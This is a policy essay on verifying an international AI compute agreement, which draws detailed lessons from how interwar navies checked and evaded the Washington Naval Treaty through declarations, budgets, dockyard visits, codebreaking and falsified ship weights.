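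The best public estimates of AI chips fall between those two values. In *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. An error of that size could turn a 5:3 ratio into 5:4.5. The smaller party would still be behind, but nobody could tell whether it had kept to its share. These intervals also describe sales by companies that publish accounts and, in Nvidia's case, some shipment totals, whereas a government that wanted to hide chips would publish neither.

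### What the current estimates can support

Estimates of the American and Chinese shares differ by more than a factor of two. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures, and finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large computing clusters, found about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gives the smallest gap, with 46 per cent for the United States and 21 per cent for China, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026).

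| Estimate | United States : China | Scaled to 5 | If China has twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | 9 : 1 | 5 : 0.6 | 5 : 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | 72 : 10 | 5 : 0.7 | 5 : 1.4 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 75 : 15 | 5 : 1 | 5 : 2 |
| Wu, in Li | 46 : 21 | 5 : 2.3 | 5 : 4.6 |

China stays behind in every row, even if it has twice the estimated compute. Outside estimates are therefore accurate enough to show that the United States leads today, but only because the lead is so large. An agreement at 5:3 would bring the two countries much closer, and the same methods could no longer show which was ahead.

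Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Wu spoke of computing capacity in general, which may include ordinary servers. Even for AI chips alone, China's share of the world total is about 18 per cent by number but only about 10 per cent by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The parties would also have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company counts towards China's share.

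Other errors would remain after the parties had agreed on definitions. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure. Uncertainty about smuggled chips alone could put China's total anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the central figure. Old data add to the problem because computing capacity, unlike a navy of the 1920s, could double in seven months. At that rate, a government that compares its own current total with a seven-month-old count of its rival's would credit the rival with half its actual capacity.

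### Second place

Existing strength would be a much harsher baseline for China than it was for Japan. On Epoch AI's figures, a "stop now" rule would hold China to about 14 per cent of the American total. Many Japanese officers thought even 60 per cent was a humiliation. In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's access to AI chips, to get a mutual deal.

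The naval case supports part of this. Katō accepted a lower share under a similar threat because he expected that an open race would leave Japan even weaker. But Japan also got the freeze on bases, and it signed a treaty that any party could end after 1936. The fleet faction's rise suggests that a threat is more useful for getting a signature than for keeping an agreement in force. Some Chinese officials or scholars already view the precedents unfavorably. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

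Expectations about the future may be a bigger obstacle than pride. In 1921 Katō thought Japan's position would worsen with time, and Hughes knew that Congress would not pay for a naval race. Today China and the United States can each believe they will gain by waiting. Wu expects China's share of global computing capacity to reach 30 per cent by 2030. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the American share to reach 80 per cent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). If both forecasts measure the same thing, they are unlikely to both be right, and the country relying on the wrong one has less reason to hold out than it thinks.

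*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American policymakers want the United States to extend its lead over China to as much as two years before it negotiates. Beijing might then prefer an early deal to a more lopsided one later. Mahmood doubts that history offers much hope for this, because no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. The Washington treaty is close to a counterexample, though it had five parties, because the United States gave up a race it was best placed to win and Japan accepted limits on its fleet. Japan fits Mahmood's other observation that a weaker state may accept a lasting disadvantage when it believes it cannot win.

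Parrack's argument makes the American threat look less necessary. With nine times China's compute, the United States could slow its own research to China's pace, using a fraction of its chips, and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. It would not need China's consent, but it would need a lead that large, and on Wu's figures the lead is closer to two to one. Parrack also warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal the resulting models.

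### The same limit for everyone

An equal cap on each training run avoids having to rank the countries. The naval treaty set this kind of limit with its 35,000-ton ceiling on each new battleship, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft with its cap of 10^24 FLOP per run.

Such a cap also works better than a ratio when measurement is poor. An observer compares each run with a fixed number and doesn't need to know the rival's total. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of two, the parties can set the cap at half the level they consider dangerous. A run that appeared legal would then not exceed that level even if its true size were double the estimate. They cannot build the same margin into a ratio, because cutting one party's share to allow for error benefits the other.

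The equality is only partial, because with seven times the hardware the United States could conduct seven times as many runs of the maximum size and run far more copies of the finished models. On Parrack's figures, if the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 left to run models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. China might still prefer this partial equality to a treaty whose text made it explicitly inferior, as the naval treaty's did Japan.

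### When companies hold the chips

National shares do not show who would have to comply with a cap. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or an average of 14 per cent each. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By Epoch AI's estimates, a pooled China would still be far behind the United States, but it would have about 70 per cent as much compute as the average of these five companies. An American company might therefore consider 5:3 a fair description of its own position against China, even though the United States leads by seven to one.

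It is also unclear whether a quota should bind the company that owns the chips or the one that uses them. Most leading AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. A limit on owners would fall on cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and a limit on users would fall on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies also merge, split and go bankrupt, while the five naval powers of 1922 were the same five in 1936. Company quotas would need rules for buying another firm's quota and for giving one to a newcomer.

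Governments may openly divide tonnage among themselves, but American antitrust law generally forbids competing companies to agree to limit what they produce. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

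If public statements of support are enough to bring a lawsuit, a written division of training compute among the same companies would be far riskier. Exchanging declarations, as the naval treaty required, would also be far riskier, because competitors who know one another's future capacity can coordinate prices or output. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one.

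A cap imposed by statute would largely avoid the difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. They could send their declarations to a regulator instead of to their competitors. An equal limit per run would be easier to legislate than company shares. To set shares, Congress would have to decide how much compute each American developer deserved, and every developer could argue for a larger share.

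## How rival navies checked one another

The 1922 treaty entitled each navy only to the others' declarations. To check them, governments read one another's budgets, sent attachés to look at shipyards and intercepted naval radio messages. According to Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, the Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI), the US Navy's intelligence branch, took on the task of uncovering violations after the conference and assumed that every signatory would try to cheat. But its staff had fallen from more than 300 in 1918 to 42 in 1920, and its attachés had so little funding that they were often chosen more for their private wealth than for their qualifications.

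### What the navies declared

A power that replaced a capital ship or aircraft carrier had to declare the new ship's dates, displacement and principal dimensions. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States lists these dimensions as the length at the waterline, the beam (the greatest width at or below the waterline) and the mean draught (the average depth of the hull below the water). The power had to declare the displacement and dimensions twice, first as planned and again as built.

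Signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty rarely had to report new battleships during the ten-year holiday in building them, and they did not have to report their own new cruisers, destroyers or submarines. A separate article required them to report any warship their yards built for a country outside the treaty. Britain would therefore have had to report a destroyer built for Chile, but not one built for the Royal Navy.

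The dimensions gave the other powers a rough check on the declared weight. A ship's displacement in tons is

W = L × B × T × c / 35

where L, B and T are the length, beam and draught in feet, and 35 is the number of cubic feet of seawater that weigh one ton. The block coefficient, c, is the share of a rectangular block of those dimensions that the underwater hull fills. It is close to 1 for a barge and much lower for a fast warship, whose hull tapers towards the ends.

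A hypothetical battleship is 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet. A block of that size holds 2,226,000 cubic feet, or 63,600 tons, of seawater. If the hull fills 55 per cent of the block, the ship weighs 34,980 tons, just under the treaty's limit of 35,000. But an outsider has to guess that percentage. A guess of 50 per cent gives 31,800 tons and a guess of 60 per cent gives 38,160, so an error of five percentage points shifts the estimate by about 9 per cent.

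That is accurate enough to expose a large lie about tonnage. A 45,000-ton ship with the example ship's length, beam and coefficient would need a draught of nearly 39 feet. An attaché with a good photograph could judge the length and perhaps the beam, but draught changes with the load, so a government that wanted to cheat would do best to understate the draught. Three thousand tons of fuel would push the example ship down by two feet or more, and the government could blame a deep-lying hull on full tanks.

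ONI often could not determine the exact tonnage of Japanese ships. Munson, drawing on the historian Douglas Ford, attributes this to deceptive statements by Japan's navy ministry and adds that ONI could not tell how far they were from the truth. The principle of declaring ships' dimensions as well as their tonnage is still useful for a compute cap. Parties could declare each data centre's power supply and cooling capacity along with its number of chips, so that anyone who falsified one figure would have to falsify the others to match.

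### Published budgets

Warships are expensive, and the Japanese government had to submit its naval spending to the Diet, Japan's parliament. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a study of American intelligence files on Japan, finds that Japan's published naval budgets between the wars were almost always truthful. In 1937 the Americans used only these budgets to compile a list of Japanese warships built, under construction or authorised, and the list was almost entirely correct. They also learned from budgets and other open sources that work had begun on the carrier *Shōkaku*, although Japan by then guarded its secrets far more closely than it had in the 1920s. The main exception was the *Yamato* class of battleships, part of whose cost the navy disguised as spending on fictitious destroyers.

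Some entries in Japan's budgets revealed more than the number of ships. The 1924 budget included 7.7 million yen to convert two unfinished capital ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, into carriers. In 1927 the American military attaché noticed a request for three million yen to put seaplanes on every cruiser, battlecruiser and battleship, which showed the navy's plans before the aircraft appeared.

Budgets revealed much less about how a ship would perform. In 1923 the American naval attaché saw a strange-looking light cruiser, *Yūbari*, and knew from the budget that the Japanese navy had built it as an experiment, but he could not find out what the experiment was. He wrongly guessed that the ship was meant for laying mines and that its odd shape would confuse enemy range-finders. The designers had been trying to fit the fighting power of a larger cruiser into a small hull.

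The Americans worried that so much freely available information might be meant to mislead them. In 1938 the naval attaché suspected censorship of the Diet's proceedings, because members discussed many naval questions in closed session and the record of the open sessions appeared only after a delay. His suspicion was reasonable, but a false budget is hard to maintain, because the navy would have had to deceive Japanese legislators and finance officials as well as foreigners, year after year. An AI company's accounts reveal less, since the company can report its total spending on equipment without saying how many chips it bought or where it put them.

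Budgets were a small part of the openly available material. Ford, quoted by Munson, estimates that naval intelligence found 95 per cent of the information it sought in Japanese-language publications that anyone could buy. Reading them was difficult, so the US Navy sent officers to Japan for several tours to learn the language before using them as attachés or analysts.

### The visits to Sasebo

In the 1920s, an attaché could also ask the host navy for information that the treaty did not require it to share. Pyke describes letters in which the American naval attaché asked the Japanese Navy Ministry about its air service, including the number of aircraft and the air stations it planned. The ministry answered in full. When one reply in 1925 said that the number of reserve personnel was "difficult to express" in figures, the attaché requested a meeting and learned that there were none. The Japanese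 officer he met was a little embarrassed and expressed interest in exchanging photographs of every ship and aircraft in service.

Visits to naval dockyards depended on the same goodwill. American officers repeatedly toured Sasebo, a yard in south-western Japan that built mainly destroyers, submarines and other light ships. On 19 December 1923 they found the commander genial and his officers frank. An ordnance specialist told the attaché that Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried at least one spare torpedo for each tube. The admission was so useful that the attaché suspected a "clever ruse".

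On the next recorded visit, in April 1925, the officer in charge seemed to have orders to keep it short, and he refused requests to see the submarines under construction and the aircraft repair shop. But in 1926 the attaché returned with an extensive description of the yard's layout, and in February 1927 he saw every ship then under construction and noted the number of dry docks and their approximate sizes. His 1927 report was so thorough that the 1928 report mostly said that little had changed.

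In 1929 Japanese hosts showed American visitors the boilers for new destroyers and gave them the technical details. They also arranged a tour of the nearby air station, which the Americans had not requested. The American attaché got close enough to the new heavy cruiser *Haguro* to correct errors in American drawings of its class. A year later he asked a worker about a destroyer's propellers, and the supervising officer told him their pitch was three metres, which the attaché then confirmed by looking.

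The last open visit took place on 27 February 1931. A naval constructor said that electric welding of warships was still experimental and that the yard did not yet trust it. Another officer volunteered that Japan lacked a good paint to keep weed and barnacles off its hulls. He also described how Japanese submarines carried their torpedo tubes, which the visitors could check against a submarine in the yard.

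Almost five years passed before the next inspection. By then the fleet faction controlled the Japanese navy, Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty, and its delegates had walked out of another naval conference in London on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The Americans entered some of Sasebo's workshops in 1936 only after protesting to the commander. They saw the carrier *Akagi* being rebuilt in dry dock, but the attaché reported that "no information of any value was given".

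Before the 1937 visit, the attaché listed what ONI still needed to know about Sasebo and marked nearly every item incomplete. The only photographs on file were three views of the harbour from 1908. During the visit, the hosts kept the Americans away from the dry docks and the building ways, the sloping platforms on which a yard assembles hulls. To the attaché's surprise, they did take the party across the harbour by launch, and the Americans could make out three submarines and the battleship *Kongō* at a distance. The attaché reported similar restrictions at every other establishment that did naval work.

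The naval powers therefore had some on-site access for about a decade, but as a courtesy that the host could shorten or withdraw without breaking the treaty. This access faded as relations worsened, when the Americans most needed it. Even at their best, the visits were a limited test of compliance. The 1922 treaty did not cap the total tonnage of the destroyers and submarines that Sasebo built, and the yards that would later build Japan's giant battleships were at Kure and Nagasaki. An attaché visiting Sasebo mainly learned how much Japan could build and how well.

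An AI company that invites foreign researchers to tour a data centre would be offering this kind of access. The visitors might learn a lot, but a government could not rely on a second invitation after a quarrel.

### Reading the other fleet's radio

American codebreaking against the Japanese navy began with a burglary in about 1922, when naval intelligence officers, federal agents and New York police opened the safe of Japan's consul general in New York and photographed every page of a Japanese naval inspector's code book. They photographed it again a year or two later to pick up changes. *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States* (Safford, 1952) gives an insider's account. Safford set up the navy's codebreaking unit in January 1924 with one civilian colleague, Agnes Meyer.

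The navy could not read messages with the stolen book alone, because the Japanese also scrambled the coded text with a cipher. Navy cryptanalysts first solved the cipher in 1926, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Period Between Wars*. The navy also needed operators who could take down Japanese Morse code, which differs from the international version, and in 1928 it opened a school for them on the roof of its Washington headquarters. Only seven of the first twenty students finished, according to *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history of the codebreaking unit. All seven went to Guam to open an intercept station. Safford counted seven people in the whole organisation in 1925 and 109 in 1936.

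American codebreakers got their best material from Japan's fleet manoeuvres. In 1930, official announcements played down the size of the exercise, but the station on Guam intercepted about 500 encrypted messages, according to NSA's *Pearl Harbor Review* (2021). The Americans first used traffic analysis, working out who was talking to whom from call signs, timing and volume without reading the text. This gave them a fairly complete list of the ships and units involved. After cryptanalysts in Washington broke the messages, they learned that the entire fleet and its shore bases had taken part. They also learned that Japan had an excellent estimate of the American war plan against it, so Japan was watching the United States too.

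The work was slow. Lieutenant Joseph Wenger took about six months to write a 115-page study of the 1933 manoeuvres, based mostly on traffic analysis. Later decrypts confirmed his study, but the navy did not complete its final report until 1937 because it lacked staff. Such delays matter less when monitoring a battleship than they would when monitoring a training run that is over in three months.

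Britain's codebreakers, the Government Code and Cypher School, were busiest when diplomats met. According to Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, they deciphered 397 messages sent by the delegations and their governments at that conference. They had broken the Japanese codes almost completely and the American ones only in part. They got less from France and Italy, which sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag.

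Delays limited the value of even the Japanese messages. On 8 February the navy ministry in Tokyo urged its delegation to hold firm on a 70 per cent ratio, but the British did not have the text until 14 March. They took only five days to read another telegram, in which the Japanese delegates told Tokyo that the Americans had practically recognised the 70 per cent principle, and hinted that the government should settle. As at Washington in 1921, the codebreakers learned what terms Japan would accept, but not whether it was keeping to the limits it had already agreed.

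In 1936 the Americans intercepted a report on the battleship *Nagato*, which was undergoing speed trials after a refit. Safford recalls that the report gave the ship's speed as more than 26 knots. The US Navy had believed the class could make only 23.5 knots and was designing its own new battleships for 24. The news alarmed the Navy Department, and the General Board raised the required speed of the *North Carolina* and *Washington* to 27 knots and that of later battleships to 28.

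Pyke puts the refitted *Nagato* at only 25 knots, and at 26.7 before the refit. If those figures are right, the Americans had underestimated the ship's speed by about three knots before the refit, and the decrypt led them to overestimate it slightly afterwards. They would still have been right to abandon a 24-knot design. The decrypt changed American ship design, but it did not show whether Japan was complying with the treaty, which did not limit speed.

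Accounts differ on how much of the Japanese navy's traffic the Americans could read. Douglas Ford, in *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, says they could decipher no more than 10 per cent because the encryption was so complicated. Safford, who was judging his own work, remembered that they had thoroughly reconstructed the main naval code by the mid-1930s and were limited chiefly by a shortage of translators. Both could be partly right, since a unit with one or two translators would pick out the messages that looked important and leave the rest. An official letter of October 1940, which Safford reproduces, rates the five main Japanese naval codes then in use. According to the letter, the Americans could read nearly every message in the administrative code but nothing current in the materiel code, which was presumably the most likely to carry technical facts about ships.

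Codebreaking also reveals only what the other side transmits, and Japan never sent the tonnage, speed or gun size of the *Yamato* class by radio. Intercepts were poor evidence for a public complaint, because a government that quoted one would have revealed that it could read the code. The US Navy kept its success with Japanese naval codes secret even from the US Army.

### Scrapping as evidence

The treaty's signatories could verify a ship's destruction far more easily than its absence. Under the treaty, a navy could dispose of a condemned ship by sinking it permanently, breaking it up, or converting it into a target, though it could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. Breaking up a ship meant removing or destroying all the machinery, boilers and armour and all the deck, side and bottom plating. Even the preliminary disarming left obvious signs, since the navy had to remove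 the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, and either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines.

Scrapping a battleship was hard to fake in a busy port. A December 1923 photograph that Munson reproduces shows the guns of scrapped battleships lying in the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Japan used the unfinished battleship *Tosa*, designed for 39,900 tons, for weapons tests and scuttled it on 9 February 1925. That was eight days before the deadline for final disposal, set at eighteen months after the treaty came into force on 17 August 1923.

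For later replacements, a navy had to start disarming the old ship by the day it completed the new one or, if the new ship was late, within four years of laying the new ship's keel. The owner had to declare both dates, so anyone with the declarations could calculate when an old battleship should lose its guns, and an attaché could go and check whether it had.

Another advantage of scrapping was that rivals had to confirm it only once, because a navy cannot restore a broken-up battleship and building another takes years. Partial disarmament could be reversed. After the London treaty of 1930, Japan kept the battlecruiser *Hiei* as a disarmed training ship. In April 1940, after the treaties had lapsed, the American attaché reported that Japan had rearmed *Hiei* and brought it up to the standard of its three sister ships, which Pyke counts among Japan's most active capital ships of the war.

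The same difference would apply to AI chips. If a party shredded its surplus chips in front of witnesses, that would be evidence they were gone for good, as the sinking of *Tosa* was, while chips it switched off or stored could return to use, as *Hiei* did. But destruction proves only that a known object is gone. In 1922 everybody knew the world's battleships by name, and the treaty listed those that could be kept, whereas nobody has a comparable list of chips.

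### The closed islands

The freeze on Pacific bases was much harder to check than the limits on ships. The islands that most worried the Americans were the former German colonies in Micronesia, which Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate. The treaty's list of Japanese islands does not name them, but the mandate forbade Japan to fortify them.

Unlike the naval treaty, the League had a body that could ask questions, the Mandates Commission. In January 1933 the press reported allegations before the commission that Japan had spent £100,000 on preparations connected with submarines (United Press Association's *Japan's Plot*). In November 1934 the commission asked the Japanese representative, Ito, about reports that Japan had turned away American astronomers who wanted to observe an eclipse. Ito called the reports tendentious (United Press Association's *Pacific Islands*). The questioning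 lasted five hours, according to a second dispatch from the agency. Ito did not explain why foreign destroyers could not enter the newly enlarged harbours, but he admitted that Japan had held manoeuvres in the islands and said that visitors were unwelcome for that reason. Japan had also refused to let an Anglican bishop land on Saipan, which was in his diocese.

The commission also compared spending on some of the islands' ports with the trade that passed through them. Price's *Japan's Island Wall*, a magazine article of January 1936, quotes the commission's remark on the "disproportion apparently existing" between the two. This was a sensible use of budget evidence, but the commission could not resolve the suspicion it raised, because a deep harbour or an airfield serves both merchants and navies. Japan replied only in general terms, saying that it was improving harbours (United Press Association's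 *Mandated Islands*).

In 1936 the United States tried to arrange for the destroyer *Alden* to visit the islands' closed ports. The State Department told its embassy in Tokyo that the ship would soon sail for Asia, and that Japan could dispel suspicion by inviting it in. The United States had already let two Japanese ships enter closed ports in Alaska and the Aleutians for years, so that Japan could see they were not fortified. According to *Before Pearl Harbour*, a 1943 newspaper report, Japan never answered this request or later ones, and the State Department gave up.

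Whether Japan was breaking its word at the time remained uncertain. *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia* notes that Japan used bases in the islands for its attacks after Pearl Harbor, but their use in December 1941 does not prove that Japan had fortified the islands while the naval treaty was in force. Secrecy alone was enough to create this fear. The Americans could not inspect the harbours, but Ford writes that they learned from radio intercepts of the 1933 manoeuvres that Japan was preparing to use the islands as bases against the American fleet in a war.

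Rival navies could track a battleship because it spent years under construction in a known yard, appeared in a budget and then had to go to sea. A Japanese fortification was easier to hide because it could be out of sight of ordinary shipping and might look like a civilian port even up close. In this respect, a rule about what a data centre computes is more like the fortification clause than the tonnage limits.

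### How accurate the picture was

The Americans were best at estimating large quantities. They tracked the number of Japan's major warships, its shipbuilding capacity and its shortage of steel and oil, and correctly concluded that Japan could not win a long war. A 1927 report compared all the oil Japan could obtain with its navy's likely consumption and found far too little for a long war with the United States. Pyke rates these strategic and industrial assessments as excellent throughout the period.

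Tonnage was harder to check. The Americans spotted most of the changes Japan made when it modernised its old battleships, such as new boilers, thicker armour and anti-torpedo bulges, but underestimated the resulting weight by several thousand tons. With an error as large as the treaty's whole 3,000-ton allowance for such work, they could not have told whether Japan had exceeded it.

Pyke calls the American record on Japanese weapons and tactics mediocre. The attachés had no specialised training in spotting changes in technology or doctrine, and Japan revealed little after 1936. The British did no better. Their naval attaché in Tokyo wrote in 1935 that he had "no knowledge of the weapon efficiency" of the Japanese fleet and doubted that anyone else had. When the Americans lacked facts, they tended to assume that Japan would build and fight as they did. This assumption was fairly accurate for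 battleships, which the two navies used in similar ways, but not for night fighting, for which Japan had developed its own methods.

Older accounts blamed racism for these errors, and ONI's reports contain plenty of it. Pyke thinks secrecy mattered more, and the timing supports this. American assessments of Japanese air power were accurate in the 1920s, when Japan was open, and got worse in the 1930s as it closed, although the prejudice had been there all along. The historian Thomas Mahnken, whom Pyke cites, also warns against blaming every failure on prejudice and points to Japanese secrecy and rapid technical change. Ford adds that the Americans correctly judged Japan's economy to be weak, which encouraged them to dismiss its navy. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because officials in Washington sometimes rejected accurate reports.

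The treaty did not limit torpedoes, so a navy could count its rival's ships without knowing about their torpedoes, but it could then misjudge how much advantage the agreed ratio gave in battle. In March 1937 the American attaché and his assistant inspected Japan's main torpedo school for the first time. They asked whether the navy was considering any torpedo wider than the usual 21 inches. Their hosts replied that a larger one would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, and hurried them over to a 21-inch model that they said was in service. The visitors believed the answer, which matched what they already thought. In fact, Japanese cruisers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s, and destroyers had followed soon after.

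By April 1940 the attaché in Tokyo had heard of 24-inch torpedoes from so many sources that he urged Washington to take the reports seriously. The Office of Naval Intelligence first acknowledged the weapon in April 1943, eight months after a Japanese force armed with it had sunk four Allied heavy cruisers in one night off Savo Island.

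## What the rivals missed: overweight cruisers and hidden battleships

Several navies between the wars built ships well above their declared weight. Foreign observers nearly always knew that the ships existed, but they had far more trouble telling that a cruiser declared at 10,000 tons weighed almost 12,000, or that a battleship they estimated at 43,000 tons weighed 64,000.

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each. Germany had not signed it, but in June 1935 it accepted separate limits on its fleet in an agreement with Britain.

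| Class | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* cruisers, Japan | 10,000 | 11,633 | 16% |
| *Mogami* cruisers, Japan | 8,500 | 11,169 | 31% |
| *Zara* cruisers, Italy | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% |
| *Scharnhorst* battleships, Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| *Bismarck* battleships, Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

Pyke's *Mogami* figure is for "normal" displacement, which includes some fuel, so it overstates how far the ships exceeded the limit when first completed. Italy's earlier *Trento* class exceeded the limit by only a few hundred tons.

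### Deceit and bad estimates

Italy cheated on purpose. According to Pyke, it knowingly designed the *Zara* class above the limit to get the most powerful cruisers it could.

Japan's excess began largely as bad engineering. The experimental cruiser *Yūbari* came out 419 tons over its designed weight, nearly 14 per cent, and every later Japanese cruiser design between the wars, including the *Takao* class, was also overweight. The naval general staff kept asking for more guns and speed than the hulls could carry. It wanted the 8,500-ton *Mogami* class to have nearly everything a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser had. The architects' first design was 1,000 tons too heavy on paper, even though they planned to save weight by welding the hull instead of riveting it.

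When *Mogami* began sea trials in March 1935, welds failed, fuel tanks ruptured and the hull bent so badly that two turrets could not turn properly. That September a typhoon damaged two ships of the class and tore the bow off a destroyer. The navy replaced almost all the welds with rivets, and the rebuilt cruisers weighed just under 13,000 tons.

The guns were a deliberate evasion. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers under the London treaty of 1930, so it could build only light cruisers, with guns of up to 6.1 inches. The general staff secretly required that the navy be able to switch the *Mogami* class quickly to 8-inch guns if Japan left the treaties. The ships badly exceeded the weight limit, but Pyke thinks Japan did not get the full benefit of the extra size because the designers had not planned for it.

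An internal German navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 lists the battleships' true weights beside the weights notified to Britain (Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*). Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, admitted the breach at Nuremberg in 1946 but blamed changes during construction. He testified that his designers had not built a big warship for a long time and had added internal bulkheads to make the hulls harder to sink. Germany had reported only the original design weight. When a British prosecutor asked why it had not told Britain about the increase, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today" (Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*).

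Growth during construction may explain the weight, but not the declarations. The memorandum also covers a planned class of 56,200 tons, for which the navy had already worked out three possible false weights (46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons), each with its own false draught. One department advised against declaring a higher tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

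The navy also knew what *Bismarck* would weigh. The navy's figure is within 30 tons of the 41,673 that NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives for the finished ship. *Bismarck* entered service only in August 1940, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939)*. In June 1938 Britain and Germany raised the limit for a single battleship to 45,000 tons, which Raeder's lawyer argued had settled the matter. Germany could then have declared the true weight without admitting to an illegal ship, but it had not done so when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

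Under a compute cap, parties would also overshoot their estimates by accident. Every gap in the table except the *Mogami*'s would fit within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin for estimates of training compute. In any one run, a party that deliberately used the whole margin would look the same as one that had estimated badly. Over many runs, though, honest estimates should be too low about as often as too high. Requiring parties to correct their declarations after each run would also make it harder to pass off a known excess as a bad forecast.

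### Why a heavy ship looked like a legal one

An extra cruiser needed a building slip, a crew and a berth, and foreign attachés would eventually have seen it in harbour. A navy could add 1,700 tons to a declared cruiser without any of these. The ship would float deeper, but it also did that with full fuel tanks. *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the *Zara* class, was 1,712 tons over the limit, which was less than the difference of about 2,600 tons between its standard and fully loaded weights.

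The declared dimensions did not expose the excess either. Germany falsified *Bismarck*'s draught as well as its weight, declaring 7.90 metres instead of 8.69. A rectangular block with the ship's declared length, beam and draught would displace about 69,000 tons of seawater, and a hull of the declared 35,000 tons would fill 51 per cent of that block. With the true draught and weight, the share is 55 per cent. Both are plausible for a fast battleship, so a foreign naval architect could not have disproved the declaration by arithmetic. In the comments on the Naval Gazing post about the treaty, its author guesses that false draughts could hide perhaps 30 per cent excess weight before the cheating became obvious.

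The published figures for *Mogami* show how ambiguous such evidence could be. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American wartime recognition sheet, gives a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. At that depth, a ship of the official 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of the block formed by its length, beam and draught, which is reasonable. But Warshipsresearch's *japanese heavy cruiser mogami harassed* (2017) reports that an American naval journal gave the draught as 18 feet in July 1937. If the hull filled the same share of this deeper block, the ship would weigh about 10,500 tons. Fuel could explain the whole difference, since the ship could carry 2,400 tons of oil, so the deeper draught does not prove cheating.

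The same sheet gives an estimated true weight of 14,000 tons. At that weight and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches, the hull would fill 88 per cent of the block, like a barge. The compilers presumably corrected the official weight but not the official draught.

British officers got a much better look at *Gorizia* in August 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel off Spain blew out part of the cruiser's bow and it had to put into Gibraltar, a British base, for repairs. A ship in dry dock shows its whole underwater hull, and anyone who has also noted how deep it floated on arrival can calculate its weight closely. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military-history blog, dockyard workers and naval personnel easily established that *Gorizia* was grossly overweight and carried more armour than its published specifications allowed. They quietly reported this, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony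 Eden, never raised it with Rome. A blog is weak evidence for what Eden said, but the discovery is easy to believe, since *Gorizia* was 17 per cent over the limit. The cruiser had been in service for more than four years before the accident gave the British this chance to examine it.

Britain was less lucky with the German battleships. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare reports that by early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division believed Germany was probably lying about *Bismarck*'s dimensions, a view that was politically inconvenient while Britain was appeasing Hitler. British naval constructors took the shallow draught Germany reported as a sign that the ship was meant for the Baltic, so the false figure misled them about its purpose as well as its weight. Their reading was reasonable, because German designers did want shallow hulls. Raeder told the court that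 deep ships could not use all stages of the Elbe, Weser and Jade.

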